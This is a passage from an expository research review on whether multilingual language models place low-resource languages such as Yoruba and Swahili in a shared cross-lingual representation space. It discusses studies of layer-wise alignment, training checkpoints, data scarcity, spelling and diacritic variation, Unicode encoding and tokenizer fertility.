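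Across all the cut-off points, the largest model's success rate averaged 0.75 in English, 0.38 in Swahili and 0.39 in Telugu. Liu and colleagues then asked whether Swahili takes a different route through the network. Because the answer to each problem is the same number in every language, they could use the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranks the correct answer without comparing words from different languages.

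Within each model, the curves for all 11 languages are very similar, with the correct answer rising in the ranking at about the same layers. If Swahili needed many extra layers before the model could work on the problem, its curve should lag behind the English one, but no such lag is apparent. This is the best evidence against the idea that low-resource languages reach the shared space at a deeper layer.

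Liu and colleagues compare the curves by eye and don't estimate a delay. The logit lens detects the answer only once it resembles an output token, and the model may have processed the question many layers earlier. The lens could therefore miss a delay of a few early layers in understanding Swahili.

Liu and colleagues also measured cosine similarity to English, using the hidden state at the end of each shortened piece of reasoning. High-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, are consistently more similar to English than low-resource ones such as Swahili and Telugu. They describe this pattern as stable across layers and reasoning steps. The weak language in the invented table shows the same persistent gap. Japanese is also less similar to English than Chinese and Russian are, although it has plenty of text.

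Unlike in the studies of translated sentences, the model here writes its own reasoning in each language, so the Swahili text may contain different steps from the English text, or worse ones. Some of the lower cosine similarity could therefore reflect different content. To check for this, the researchers separated problems that the model solved from those it failed. German stays close to English in both cases, and Thai is closer when the answer is correct. Swahili is less similar to English whether the answer is right or wrong, which makes it less likely that failed reasoning explains the whole gap. The researchers suggest that the model handles Swahili in a more independent region, shaped less by the mostly English later stages of training, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

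The English probe in Gemma 4 suggests something similar for Swahili. Its accuracy on Swahili rises and falls with its accuracy on Danish but stays lower. Its Yoruba scores in the earlier table are all close to chance, so they give no sign that Yoruba reaches the shared space.

### Larger models and separate languages

One might expect the gap to disappear as models grow. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that larger models in two families moved away from English in the middle layers. They tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, in three sizes each, on multiple-choice questions. At every fourth layer they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer choices written in the language of the prompt with that of the same choices in English:

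r = log( p(choices in the prompt's language) / p(choices in English) )

A positive r means that the hidden states are closer to words of the prompt's language than to English words. The smaller models show the familiar detour through English, with r positive in the early layers, negative in the middle and positive again near the output. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, r turns positive at layer 22, a little before the halfway point, and stays positive.

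Across languages, a higher r often went with less *positive transfer*, the share of questions the model answers correctly in one language that it also answers correctly in another. The strength of this relationship depended on the test. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation was −0.5 in the smallest Qwen model, −0.1 in the middle one and 0 in the largest. On a test of everyday reasoning in only ten languages, it was about −0.9 or stronger in all three. Lim and colleagues suspect that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve the same knowledge separately in several languages, so processing away from English is less of a disadvantage for them.

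These results measure closeness to English words, which is narrower than closeness to the shared space. In BLOOM, the middle layers match translations without favouring English. A large Gemma model could likewise use fewer English-like states and still represent a French and a Yoruba sentence similarly. The values of r are also averages over languages, so they don't show that size separates low-resource languages more than others.

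The one result specific to Yoruba comes from a test of general knowledge in 15 languages, where correct answers carried over poorly to Swahili and Yoruba. According to Lim and colleagues, knowledge from other languages remained inaccessible in Yoruba even in larger models. Their evidence is the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the models could be failing to read the question, retrieve the fact or choose between the Yoruba options.

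### Japanese and Korean

Japanese and Korean join the shared space less completely than Dutch does, so lack of text cannot be the whole explanation. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ran the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean through the 32-layer Llama 3 8B and plotted the last token's hidden state along the two directions of greatest variation. In the early layers, Japanese and Korean form their own clouds. They approach the English cloud towards the middle layers but don't merge with it completely, and they separate again at the end. Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout.

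The plots show only two of several thousand dimensions, but counting shared neighbours gives a similar result. Tezuka and Inoue compared each question's five nearest neighbours among the English questions with its five nearest among the translated ones. For all four languages, the two lists overlap most in the middle layers.

They then looked for the components that move a language towards the shared space. Part of every layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Neuron i adds a fixed vector v_i to the hidden state, multiplied by the strength a_i of its response to the current token. Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron by whether its contribution brings the hidden state h closer to a target point C:

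score_i = average over sentences of [ cos(h + a_i v_i, C) − cos(h, C) ]

In layers 1 to 20, C is the midpoint between the average hidden states of English and the other language. The researchers call the highest-scoring neurons *transfer neurons*. They found a second group, in the later layers, that moves hidden states back towards the output language.

Switching off the top 1,000 neurons of the first group, about 0.2% of all the neurons in the model, left Japanese and Korean questions hardly more similar to their English translations than to unrelated English questions. Dutch and Italian kept more of that difference in similarity, presumably because they were near English to begin with. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers changed almost nothing. The score measures only movement towards an average, so removing the top-scoring neurons need not have disrupted the matching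 of individual meanings as well.

Different languages use many of the same transfer neurons. Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their top 1,000, Japanese and Korean about 680, and Japanese and Dutch about 560. The study includes no low-resource language, so we don't know whether Yoruba uses these shared neurons or whether its neurons are too weak to move it fully into the shared space.

Japanese and Korean differ from English in script, grammar and vocabulary, and five languages are too few to tell which of these differences matters. But a language can have abundant text and still join the shared space only in part, so incomplete joining is not by itself a sign that a language has little text.

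### Crowding within a language

Degeneration is the crowding together of hidden states within a single language, whereas the comparisons so far have been between languages. Meyer and Buys made the broadest study of it, covering 30 languages and nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

They used two measures. For the first, they drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens from sentences in one language and averaged the cosine similarity between each pair's hidden states. A value near 1 means that the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, forming a narrow cone.

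The second, *IsoScore*, describes how evenly the hidden states spread over the available dimensions. Let v₁, …, v_d be the variances of the hidden states along their d main directions. The formula can then be rearranged into

IsoScore = (D − 1) / (d − 1), where D = (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

D is the effective number of dimensions in use. With four dimensions of equal variance, D is 4 and the score is 1. If the variances are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, D is about 1.5 and the score is 0.16. Meyer and Buys computed the score from 5,000 tokens per language and layer.

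Neither measure compares a language with any other. The three imaginary languages from the first section show what follows from this.

| Measure within one language | English | Shifted | Rotated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | −0.47 | 0.99 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| IsoScore | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The rotated language has the same mean cosine and IsoScore as English, yet the English probe mislabelled all its sentences. A probe trained on English can therefore fail on a language even when that language's sentences are not crowded together. The merged language, which scored 0.95 on CKA, has an IsoScore of 0 because all its points lie on one line. The shifted language has a mean cosine of almost 1 because it lies far from the origin, although its sentences are as spread out as the English ones. A high mean cosine may therefore reflect only an offset, which cannot cause a low IsoScore.

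Meyer and Buys ranked the languages by the amount of text in MADLAD-400, a large web corpus, because the developers have not published what the models trained on. They correlated this ranking with each measure. A negative correlation for the mean cosine, or a positive one for IsoScore, means languages with less text tend to be more crowded. The columns run from the input vectors (0%) to the final layer (100%).

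| Model | Cosine, 0% | Cosine, 25% | Cosine, 50% | Cosine, 75% | Cosine, 100% | IsoScore, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.52 | −0.84 | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.24 | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.85 | −0.90 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | −0.56 | −0.76 | −0.85 | −0.82 | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.56 | −0.78 | −0.91 | −0.85 | −0.74 | 0.73 |
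| Qwen 3 8B | −0.56 | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.17 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.54 | 0.80 | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.52 | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The pattern is strongest in Llama. From a quarter of the way through the network to the end, the mean cosine follows the ranking of languages by amount of text almost exactly, and the correlation reaches −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen is similar until the final layer, where the correlation weakens. Some of the correlation is already present at 0%, before any computation. The input vector depends only on the token, so this part must come from the tokens each language uses and the vectors learned for them in training.

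Gemma differs from this pattern in the early layers. At the 25% mark, all three Gemma models have positive correlations, so languages with more text tend to be more crowded there. The correlation has turned negative by the halfway point in the 4B and 12B models, but only by the 75% mark in the 1B model. Gemma's mean cosine is also high in most layers regardless of language, then drops steeply at the end. Meyer and Buys suggest that this could result from the way Gemma rescales hidden states before and after each step of a layer, from its larger token list or from other differences in training, but they did not test these explanations. These high values are one reason to be careful with raw cosines from Gemma models, such as those that Sin and colleagues report.

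IsoScore gives less consistent results inside the network. In the middle layers, its correlation with the amount of text is close to zero in Llama and Qwen and clearly positive in Gemma. The final layer is the only one where the correlations for both measures have the expected sign in all nine models, and Meyer and Buys consider this their most dependable result. With 30 languages, though, a rank correlation weaker than about 0.36 could easily be due to chance, and both final-layer correlations for Gemma 3 12B are weaker than that.

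In the final layer, after the shared space, the model turns hidden states into scores for the next token. Two hidden states that point in almost the same direction give the candidate tokens almost the same ranking, which makes it harder to choose the right word for each. Crowding in the final layer could therefore make a model write worse Yoruba even if it understood the Yoruba input well, but it doesn't show whether the language joined the shared space in the middle layers early, late or never. Meyer and Buys later tried to close the gap by training models against this crowding.

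The amount of text is also hard to separate from other properties of these languages. The upper two of Meyer and Buys's five tiers contain twelve European languages and Turkish. All 17 languages in the lower three, including Yoruba, are spoken mainly in Africa, and only Afrikaans is closely related to the European ones. A correlation with the amount of text is therefore partly a comparison between two regions. The smooth ordering in Llama continues within the tiers of African languages, which suggests that the amount of text does matter. Meyer and Buys claim only that it is a strong and consistent factor, not necessarily the main one.

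Amharic is the clearest exception. Its values are not what we would expect from its amount of text, and its curve through the layers looks unlike those of the other languages in its tier. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script, since Amharic is the only one of the 30 languages not written in Latin script and shares no tokens with the rest. They report that their main finding holds when they analyse only the Latin-script languages. Amharic can still have a relatively good probe score in Gemma 4, because a language can be unusually crowded internally without being far from English.

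## Do low-resource languages join the shared space later in training?

Having little training text probably delays a language's entry into the shared space, but no study has yet followed Yoruba through training and shown that it joins later than other languages. Most studies of this kind leave out African languages or report only averages over many languages. The clearest evidence about the effect of scarce text comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of it.

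### How researchers study training

Researchers run the same sentences through a model's *checkpoints*, the copies saved during training, and repeat a measurement such as CKA or probe transfer on each copy. They can then plot the results over training time for each language. The language whose curve rises last is the last to join the shared space.

The timing depends partly on how often the model sees the language. Suppose a language makes up a share s of the training text, and its sentences begin to match their English translations once the model has read N tokens of it. The language then joins when the model has read

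T = N / s

tokens in total. If N is 1 billion (an invented figure), a language with a 1% share joins after 100 billion tokens. A language with a 0.01% share would need 10 trillion, and if training stops at 4 trillion, it never joins. A language can therefore be no harder to learn than French and still join late or not at all. In practice, N isn't fixed. What a model has learned from other languages may lower it, and reading the same few texts repeatedly may raise it.

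Measurements on checkpoints also need an untrained model as a baseline, because otherwise some similarity that exists before training would look like early alignment. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, compared four English–Finnish models with an untrained one. Even in the untrained model, Finnish sentences had a higher cosine similarity with their English translations than with random English sentences, perhaps because translations share names and therefore tokens.

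Test scores are a poor substitute for measuring hidden states. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning changed by up to 10 percentage points between consecutive checkpoints in Yoruba and up to 16 in Igbo, but only about one point in German. With so much noise, we could easily misjudge when a model began to handle Yoruba. The task matters too. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work on XLM-R, an older multilingual model, in which the best checkpoint varied with the language and the task.

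### Shared neurons in BLOOM

Early studies used BLOOM because it was long the only leading multilingual model with public checkpoints. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) examined three small versions of it. For each language, they found the 50 dimensions of the hidden state that best reveal a grammatical feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, then counted how many of these dimensions two languages share. The overlap tended to rise during training, but in each of the two smaller models it fell almost to zero at one checkpoint. Those checkpoints also did worse in English, and Wang and colleagues say a fault in saving them could be the reason. Most of their results are averages over pairs of languages, which don't show the order in which languages joined the shared space.

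In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied the smallest BLOOM model in more detail, leaving out two checkpoints that appeared to be corrupted. They chose 200 concepts, such as earthquake and joy, and collected English sentences with and without each concept. They machine-translated the sentences and measured how well each neuron's activity separates sentences with the concept from those without it in each language. If these scores correlate strongly between Spanish and Yoruba, the same neurons respond to a concept in both.

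Yoruba is one of 19 languages from sub-Saharan Africa in this comparison. Across all the languages, the correlations are weak at step 1,000 of training, much stronger by step 100,000, and hardly change after that. In the finished model, any two languages share about a sixth of the 500 neurons that respond most selectively to a concept, and the overlap is greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

Riemenschneider and Frank don't report when each language joined, and their checkpoints are too far apart to show it. After step 10,000, the next checkpoint they use is at step 100,000. If Spanish joined at step 20,000 and Yoruba at step 80,000, both would first appear in the shared space at step 100,000. Yoruba is unlikely to have joined much later than that, because its correlations would then have kept rising. In this small model, Yoruba had probably moved as close to the other languages by step 100,000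 as it ever would.

The researchers attribute the rise to compression. They propose that a model with limited capacity first represents a concept separately in each language, then merges these representations to save space. To test this, they set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values and let the model write freely. With neurons chosen from Spanish text, the model wrote mainly Spanish at step 10,000. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English. Neurons chosen from Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint, so it is unclear whether Swahili ever went through a language-specific stage. The model may have been too poor at writing Swahili for the test to show one.

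Riemenschneider and Frank also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text in 16 languages, including Zulu, Shona, Swahili and Xhosa, which belong to the Bantu branch of Niger-Congo. Related languages had begun to align with each other by step 512 of about 131,000. The Germanic and Romance languages aligned better with each other than either group did with the Bantu languages, although all of them use the Latin script. The amount of text can't explain this difference, since it was the same for every language. The difference may come from the family relationship between Germanic and Romance, or from lower-quality web text in the Bantu languages.

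### Shared concepts in EuroLLM

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) studies 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. It uses *activation patching*, which replaces hidden states during a run to see how the output changes. In one example, the model translates the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and the researchers average the word's hidden states across these translations. Then, while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they replace that word's hidden states from a middle layer onwards with the average. If the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must contain a concept that the model can express in a language that did not contribute to it.

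They did this for 256 pairs of concepts, with English, Russian and Chinese as the output languages. From early in training, for most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word about as often as, or more often than, it did when translating normally. As a control, the researchers inserted hidden states from a prompt that only copies an English word. These worked best at first when the output was English, but the multilingual average did nearly as well. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept spaces emerge early, without a long language-specific stage first.

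This seems to contradict the BLOOM results, possibly because the two studies cover different periods of training. The first EuroLLM checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens. BLOOM's smallest model was trained on about 341 billion tokens over 600,000 steps, so it had processed only about 6 billion by step 10,000, when Spanish neurons still produced Spanish, and about 57 billion by step 100,000. EuroLLM could have passed through a similar stage before its first checkpoint.

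EuroLLM's ability to translate single words depends on each language's share of its training text. English made up half of that text for most of training, French and Spanish about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added more high-quality text and replaced translations centred on English with translations linking many languages. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new translations helped these languages align. Leino and Tiedemann's results cast some doubt on this explanation. They trained four models with translated sentence pairs as 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text, and all four reached about the same alignment between English and Finnish. At most, the pairs sped up the early phase. However, the experiment did not include translations between more than two languages.

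None of this shows when an African language joins the shared space. The EuroLLM tests include Swahili, but the model's training data does not. Even Estonian has plentiful data compared with Yoruba. One percent of EuroLLM's 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, while the MADLAD-400 web corpus has at most 500 million characters of Yoruba.

Körner and colleagues repeated part of the work on two larger models, and the results are more relevant to low-resource languages. One of the models, Apertus 8B, was trained on text in 1,811 languages. Patching already worked at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and ordinary translation into English improved little after that for most of the tested languages. Swahili kept improving, which could mean that it joined the shared space late, or that the model was still learning Swahili words after the language had joined.

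The other model, OLMo-2 7B, was trained on English text that accidentally included small amounts of other languages. Patching became more successful as training went on, and the researchers suggest that alignment came later because the other languages appeared only by chance. French and Spanish were scarce in the training text too. If this explanation is right, too little text can delay alignment for any language, including those that align early in other models.

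### Delays without scarce text

A language can also align slowly when it has plenty of text. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained small models on equal amounts of English and one other language, and scored each checkpoint with the sentence-matching test that Kargaran and colleagues used. Alignment rose most over training for Arabic and Chinese, which use different scripts from English, although they had as much text as German and French.

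The tokenizer also made a difference. von Rad and colleagues compared a tokenizer whose 64,000 entries covered 419 languages with one that covered only the five languages in the study. The five-language tokenizer gave better matching in the early and middle layers, and this advantage appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion tokens. In the finished model, German sentences first reached a 90% match with English at layer 11 of 16 with the five-language tokenizer, and at layer 13 with the 419-language one. A poor tokenizer can therefore make even German reach the shared space at a deeper layer.

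### Separate models with equal amounts of text

In multilingual models, low-resource languages nearly always have a small share of the text, and the tokenizer also covers them less well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the Goldfish models, each trained on only one language, with its own weights and vocabulary. Their developers trained them on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 MB of text, adjusted so that each amount carries similar information in every language.

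For two such models, the researchers computed CKA on translated sentences. They then put the sentences of one language in random order and computed it again. The difference,

gap = CKA(matched) − CKA(shuffled)

shows how much of the similarity depends on sentences having the same meaning. Among nine mostly high-resource languages with 1,000 MB each, the gap in the last layer averaged 0.61 on one standard set of translations. Matched CKA rose at every step from 5 to 1,000 MB. The models for the two larger amounts also have about three times as many parameters, so the rise from 10 to 100 MB could partly reflect model size. The rises from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB can't.

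Zhou and colleagues then paired the English model with models of four languages that they class as low-resource, again with 1,000 MB each. These are the results for the middle layer:

| Language | Matched CKA | Shuffled CKA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the last layer, the gaps for the four languages range from 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. The researchers describe this as the same range as for high-resource pairs, which is reasonable for three of the languages but overstated for Amharic. Amharic's matched score is as high as the others', but its shuffled score is also high, so less of the similarity comes from matching meanings.

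With enough text, Swahili sentences end up arranged much like English ones, so Swahili is not inherently hard to align. Since similarity also grows with the amount of text, a language that a model has rarely seen should align later, or less fully, than one it has seen often. This inference is based on separate finished models rather than checkpoints of a single one. Zhou and colleagues tested the four low-resource languages only at 1,000 MB, so the evidence that similarity grows with more text comes from the other nine languages. They did not test Yoruba, and MADLAD-400 probably has too little Yoruba text to train a model on 1,000 MB.

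CKA ignores rotations, though, and these models differ by a large one. Among the nine main languages, the nearest hidden state in the other model matched the correct translation only 0.2% of the time. After a Procrustes rotation, it matched 89% of the time. The researchers also inserted hidden states for a country from the English model into the German one. With the rotation, this raised the probability of that country's capital in 85% of cases, but without it, the result was worse than chance. A multilingual model would have to learn a common orientation for Yoruba and English during training, and the Goldfish experiment can't show how much Yoruba text that would take.

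## Why do these languages end up apart?

Low-resource languages tend to have several disadvantages at once, and any of them could keep a language out of the shared space. They have little text, and much of it is poor. Tokenizers cut their words into small pieces. Many of these languages differ from English in script, vocabulary or grammar, and few documents pair them with a better-covered language. Scarce text is the cause with the most evidence, and controlled experiments show that the tokenizer matters too. In Yoruba, the same word can also be spelled several ways in training text, and these spellings have few tokens in common.

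### Little text

A model can learn that a Yoruba word and an English word have similar meanings if they occur in similar contexts, but a rare word appears in few contexts. To isolate the effect of having little text, researchers have to vary the amount of text while keeping the language, tokenizer and text quality the same. The Goldfish models come closest to this test, and their languages became more alike as the amount of text grew.

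Yoruba's shortage of text has little to do with its number of speakers. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that Luxembourgish has only about 400,000 speakers, yet it has more Wikipedia articles than Yoruba and more text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *Yankari* (2024), Akpobi collected about 30 million tokens of non-religious Yoruba text from 13 websites.

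### Poor text

Even these small amounts can overstate how much useful text a model has to learn from. Akpobi examined the Yoruba part of CulturaX, a web dataset in 167 languages, and found that 24.48% of it was duplicates. It also contained machine-translated pages, text in other languages and a lot of religious material. In the Yoruba part of Wura, a dataset of African languages, 18% of the entries contained the word "asteroidi" (asteroid). After cleaning and removing duplicates, Akpobi had about 45% of the entries left, although the paper's figures for Wura's original size are inconsistent.

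Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues (2026) report in *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* that the Bible and publications of Jehovah's Witnesses make up most of the Yoruba text in the standard multilingual corpora. They argue that models trained on this text handle scripture well and contemporary speech poorly. But religious text is often spelled more accurately than text from Yoruba news sites, so removing it would leave text that is more varied but has more spelling errors.

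Early work on this problem used *word embeddings*, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019) had native speakers translate 353 English word pairs into Yoruba, then checked whether pairs that people consider closely related also had similar embeddings. The table shows the correlation with human ratings for fastText, which builds vectors from words and fragments of words, and CWE, which uses words and single characters.

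| Training text | Words in vocabulary (fastText) | fastText | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21,730 | 0.14 | – |
| Wikipedia and Common Crawl | 151,125 | 0.07 | – |
| Small collection with correct spelling | 12,268 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus BBC news with poor spelling | 17,492 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All the text collected by the researchers | 44,560 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The first two rows are ready-made embeddings from Facebook. In the larger set, about 135,000 of the supposedly Yoruba words belonged to other languages, mostly English, French and Arabic. The small collection did much better with less than a tenth of the vocabulary. The harm from poor spelling is less clear, because adding the BBC text slightly lowered the fastText score but raised the CWE score. The largest collection gave the best result, but over 80% of it came from JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witness texts that the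 researchers' Yoruba speakers rated as high quality. English embeddings reached 0.67 and 0.78 on the original version of the test.

Better embeddings can also be easier to align with English. In *Edeflip* (2025), Abioye and Ge used Procrustes to rotate English and Yoruba embeddings onto each other, then looked up the nearest Yoruba word for each of about 160 English words. When the embeddings were first centred and rescaled, those from Wikipedia gave the correct translation 12% of the time, and those from curated text did so 19% of the time. Without that step, the curated embeddings did worse than the Wikipedia ones, at 7% against 11%. The curated set also had about five times as many words, so its higher accuracy after rescaling could come from quality, quantity or both.

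In a newer experiment, Túbòsún and colleagues kept the amount of text constant. They trained two versions of a simple program to restore missing accents and dots, one on about 200,000 words from their own corpus and the other on the same amount from MENYO-20k, an older collection that consists largely of news. Both versions restored about 84% of words correctly on MENYO-20k's test sentences. On sentences from the new corpus, the version trained on MENYO-20k fell to 78%, while the version trained on the new corpus reached 87%. The kind of text therefore matters as well as the amount, although the same people wrote the new corpus's training and test sentences, which probably raises the second version's score. The experiment did not measure hidden states directly. Doing so would require training two language models on equal amounts of good and bad Yoruba text and comparing their alignment with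 English.

### One word, several spellings

Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet with two kinds of marks. A dot below a letter changes its sound. The vowels ẹ and ọ are more open than e and o, and ṣ sounds like English "sh". An accent above a vowel shows its tone, acute for high and grave for low, while a mid tone usually has no mark. Both kinds of marks distinguish words. For example, *oko* means "farm", *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle" and *ọkọ́* means "hoe".

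In *Yorùbá in Unicode* (2026), Túbòsún traces these conventions from Samuel Crowther's 1843 dictionary, which used marks inconsistently, through an 1875 conference that adopted the underdots, to a 1965 reform proposal to mark tone throughout. Many writers still leave the marks out, often because the marks are hard to type on their keyboards. Túbòsún found at least 55 possible English meanings for the unmarked sentence "Baba mi ni oko nla", including "Father moved inside the big farm" and "My bronze is a big car". Some people use English-style spellings instead of the marks, such as "Adeybaryor" for the name Adébáyọ̀.

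*Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites an earlier study of a corpus of about a million words. In that corpus, 85% of words carried marks, and removing the marks left 32% of the distinct spellings with two or more possible readings.

Even a correctly marked word can have more than one encoding. Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, gives each character a number called a *code point*, and the common UTF-8 format stores each code point as one to four bytes. The letter ọ has its own code point, but it can also be written as a plain o followed by a code point for the dot. *Composed* form (NFC) uses the single code point wherever one exists, and *decomposed* form (NFD) uses separate ones.

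The letter ọ̀ has no single code point, so even composed text needs a separate code point for its accent. Vietnamese has single code points for similar letters, such as ộ. Túbòsún explains that Yoruba's ọ́, ọ̀, ẹ́ and ẹ̀ had not received them when the Unicode Consortium froze the rules for composed text, and that adding them now would not change the composed form. The table gives the bytes for *ọkọ̀* in hexadecimal, with slashes between letters.

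| Spelling of "vehicle" | Code points | Bytes | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 4 | E1 BB 8D / 6B / E1 BB 8D CC 80 | 9 |
| Decomposed | 6 | 6F CC A3 / 6B / 6F CC A3 CC 80 | 9 |
| Decomposed, with a short line instead of each dot | 6 | 6F CC A9 / 6B / 6F CC A9 CC 80 | 9 |
| Without marks | 3 | 6F / 6B / 6F | 3 |

The first three spellings look almost the same on screen. Many tokenizers work on bytes and join frequent sequences into single tokens, so they can split the three quite differently. In the worst case, a tokenizer that has learned no joins for marked letters turns this three-letter word into nine tokens. Some tokenizers first convert all text to composed form, which removes the difference between the first two rows. This conversion doesn't turn the short line into a dot or restore missing marks.

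Suppose that *oko*, *ọkọ*, *ọkọ̀* and *ọkọ́* each occur 1,000 times in a model's training text, and that half of the occurrences have lost any marks they should have. The spelling "oko" then occurs 2,500 times: 1,000 times for a farm and 500 times for each of the other three words. If a fifth of the marked text is decomposed, the marked word for a vehicle occurs 400 times in one encoding and 100 times in the other. The word for a vehicle therefore appears in three forms, and the most common, "oko", means "vehicle" only 20% of the time. A model can learn from context that the forms belong together, but that takes text, which is scarce in Yoruba.

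This happens in real corpora. Túbòsún and colleagues spent months checking nearly 25,000 Yoruba sentences by hand, but later found that 15,451 of the 25,001 lines in their file were not in composed form. Both encodings often appeared in the same sentence. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) had to convert JW300 to composed form before combining its Yoruba text with text from the Bible. Akpobi's sample entry for Yankari, a report of a plane crash, has no marks at all and writes *ọkọ̀* as "oko".

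Removing all the marks might work better, since it would merge the different spellings of each word. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2020) tried this on Yoruba Wikipedia in *The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings*. On the same kind of word-pair test that Alabi and colleagues used, removing the marks raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.24 to 0.90 with one method and from 0.45 to 0.60 with another.

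The 0.90 is hard to believe, since it is higher than the English scores. The test words still had their marks, so most would have been missing from a vocabulary without marks, and the scores may come from very few pairs. With five pairs, for example, this type of correlation can only change in steps of 0.1, which fits both 0.90 and 0.60. Adewumi and colleagues report that unmarked training text also did better on an unmarked word list, but don't give the scores. Removing marks may therefore help, by an unknown amount, but it makes more words ambiguous.

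None of these experiments measures how spelling affects the shared space. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same Yoruba sentences with and without marks and comparing how closely each version aligns with English. If most of the training text lacks marks, fully marked test sentences could make Yoruba look more distant from English than it would in the spelling people usually type.

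### Tokenization

Researchers usually describe how finely a tokenizer cuts up a language by its *fertility*, the average number of tokens per word. For *The African Language Tax* (2026), Somide measured it on professionally translated sentences in 19 African languages, using eleven tokenizers, and divided each result by the fertility of English:

premium = (tokens per word in the language) / (tokens per word in English)

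All the African languages, including Yoruba, have a premium above 1. The median is 1.88 with GPT-5's tokenizer. The mean is 3.31 with an older OpenAI tokenizer and 2.38 with Gemma 4's, the best of those tested. Non-Latin scripts raise these means. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the premium is 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script.

Somide interprets the premium as how many more tokens are needed to express the same meaning, which is right only if both versions have the same number of words. If a translation uses 25 words where the English uses 20, a premium of 1.88 means 2.35 times as many tokens. This matters for Yoruba because its words are short. Túbòsún and colleagues' corpus has about 4.6 characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, while English text usually has closer to six. Tokens per word may therefore understate how finely tokenizers split Yoruba.

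High fertility, meaning many tokens per word, could keep a language apart in two ways. The vector for a single token such as "water" already carries some meaning, but the vectors for fragments that occur in many unrelated words do not, so the early layers have to combine the fragments before the model can represent the word's meaning. Splitting words into more tokens also means that every billion training tokens contain less text in the language.

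von Rad and colleagues isolated this factor better than anyone else. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each and changed only the tokenizer between otherwise matching models. Besides the tokenizers for 419 and five languages, they tested ones of the same size for 20 and two. The fewer languages a tokenizer covered, the more entries each language generally had.

To see whether adding English helped the other language, they compared the prediction errors of models trained on one language or on both, after the same amount of text in the language being tested:

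transfer = (error with one language − error with both) / error with one language

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer with a 90% match, English–German | Transfer from English (%) | Transfer into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

The transfer figures are averages over German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Negative values mean that training on both languages made predictions slightly worse. A better tokenizer aligned German with English up to three layers earlier, but had little or no effect on transfer.

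The models with better tokenizers also shared more factual knowledge between languages. For facts that a model knew in both languages, the researchers switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language. They divided the damage in the other language by the damage from switching off that language's own neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. This ratio was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic with the two-language tokenizers, compared with 0.34 and 0.10 with the 419-language tokenizer. Chinese showed little improvement.

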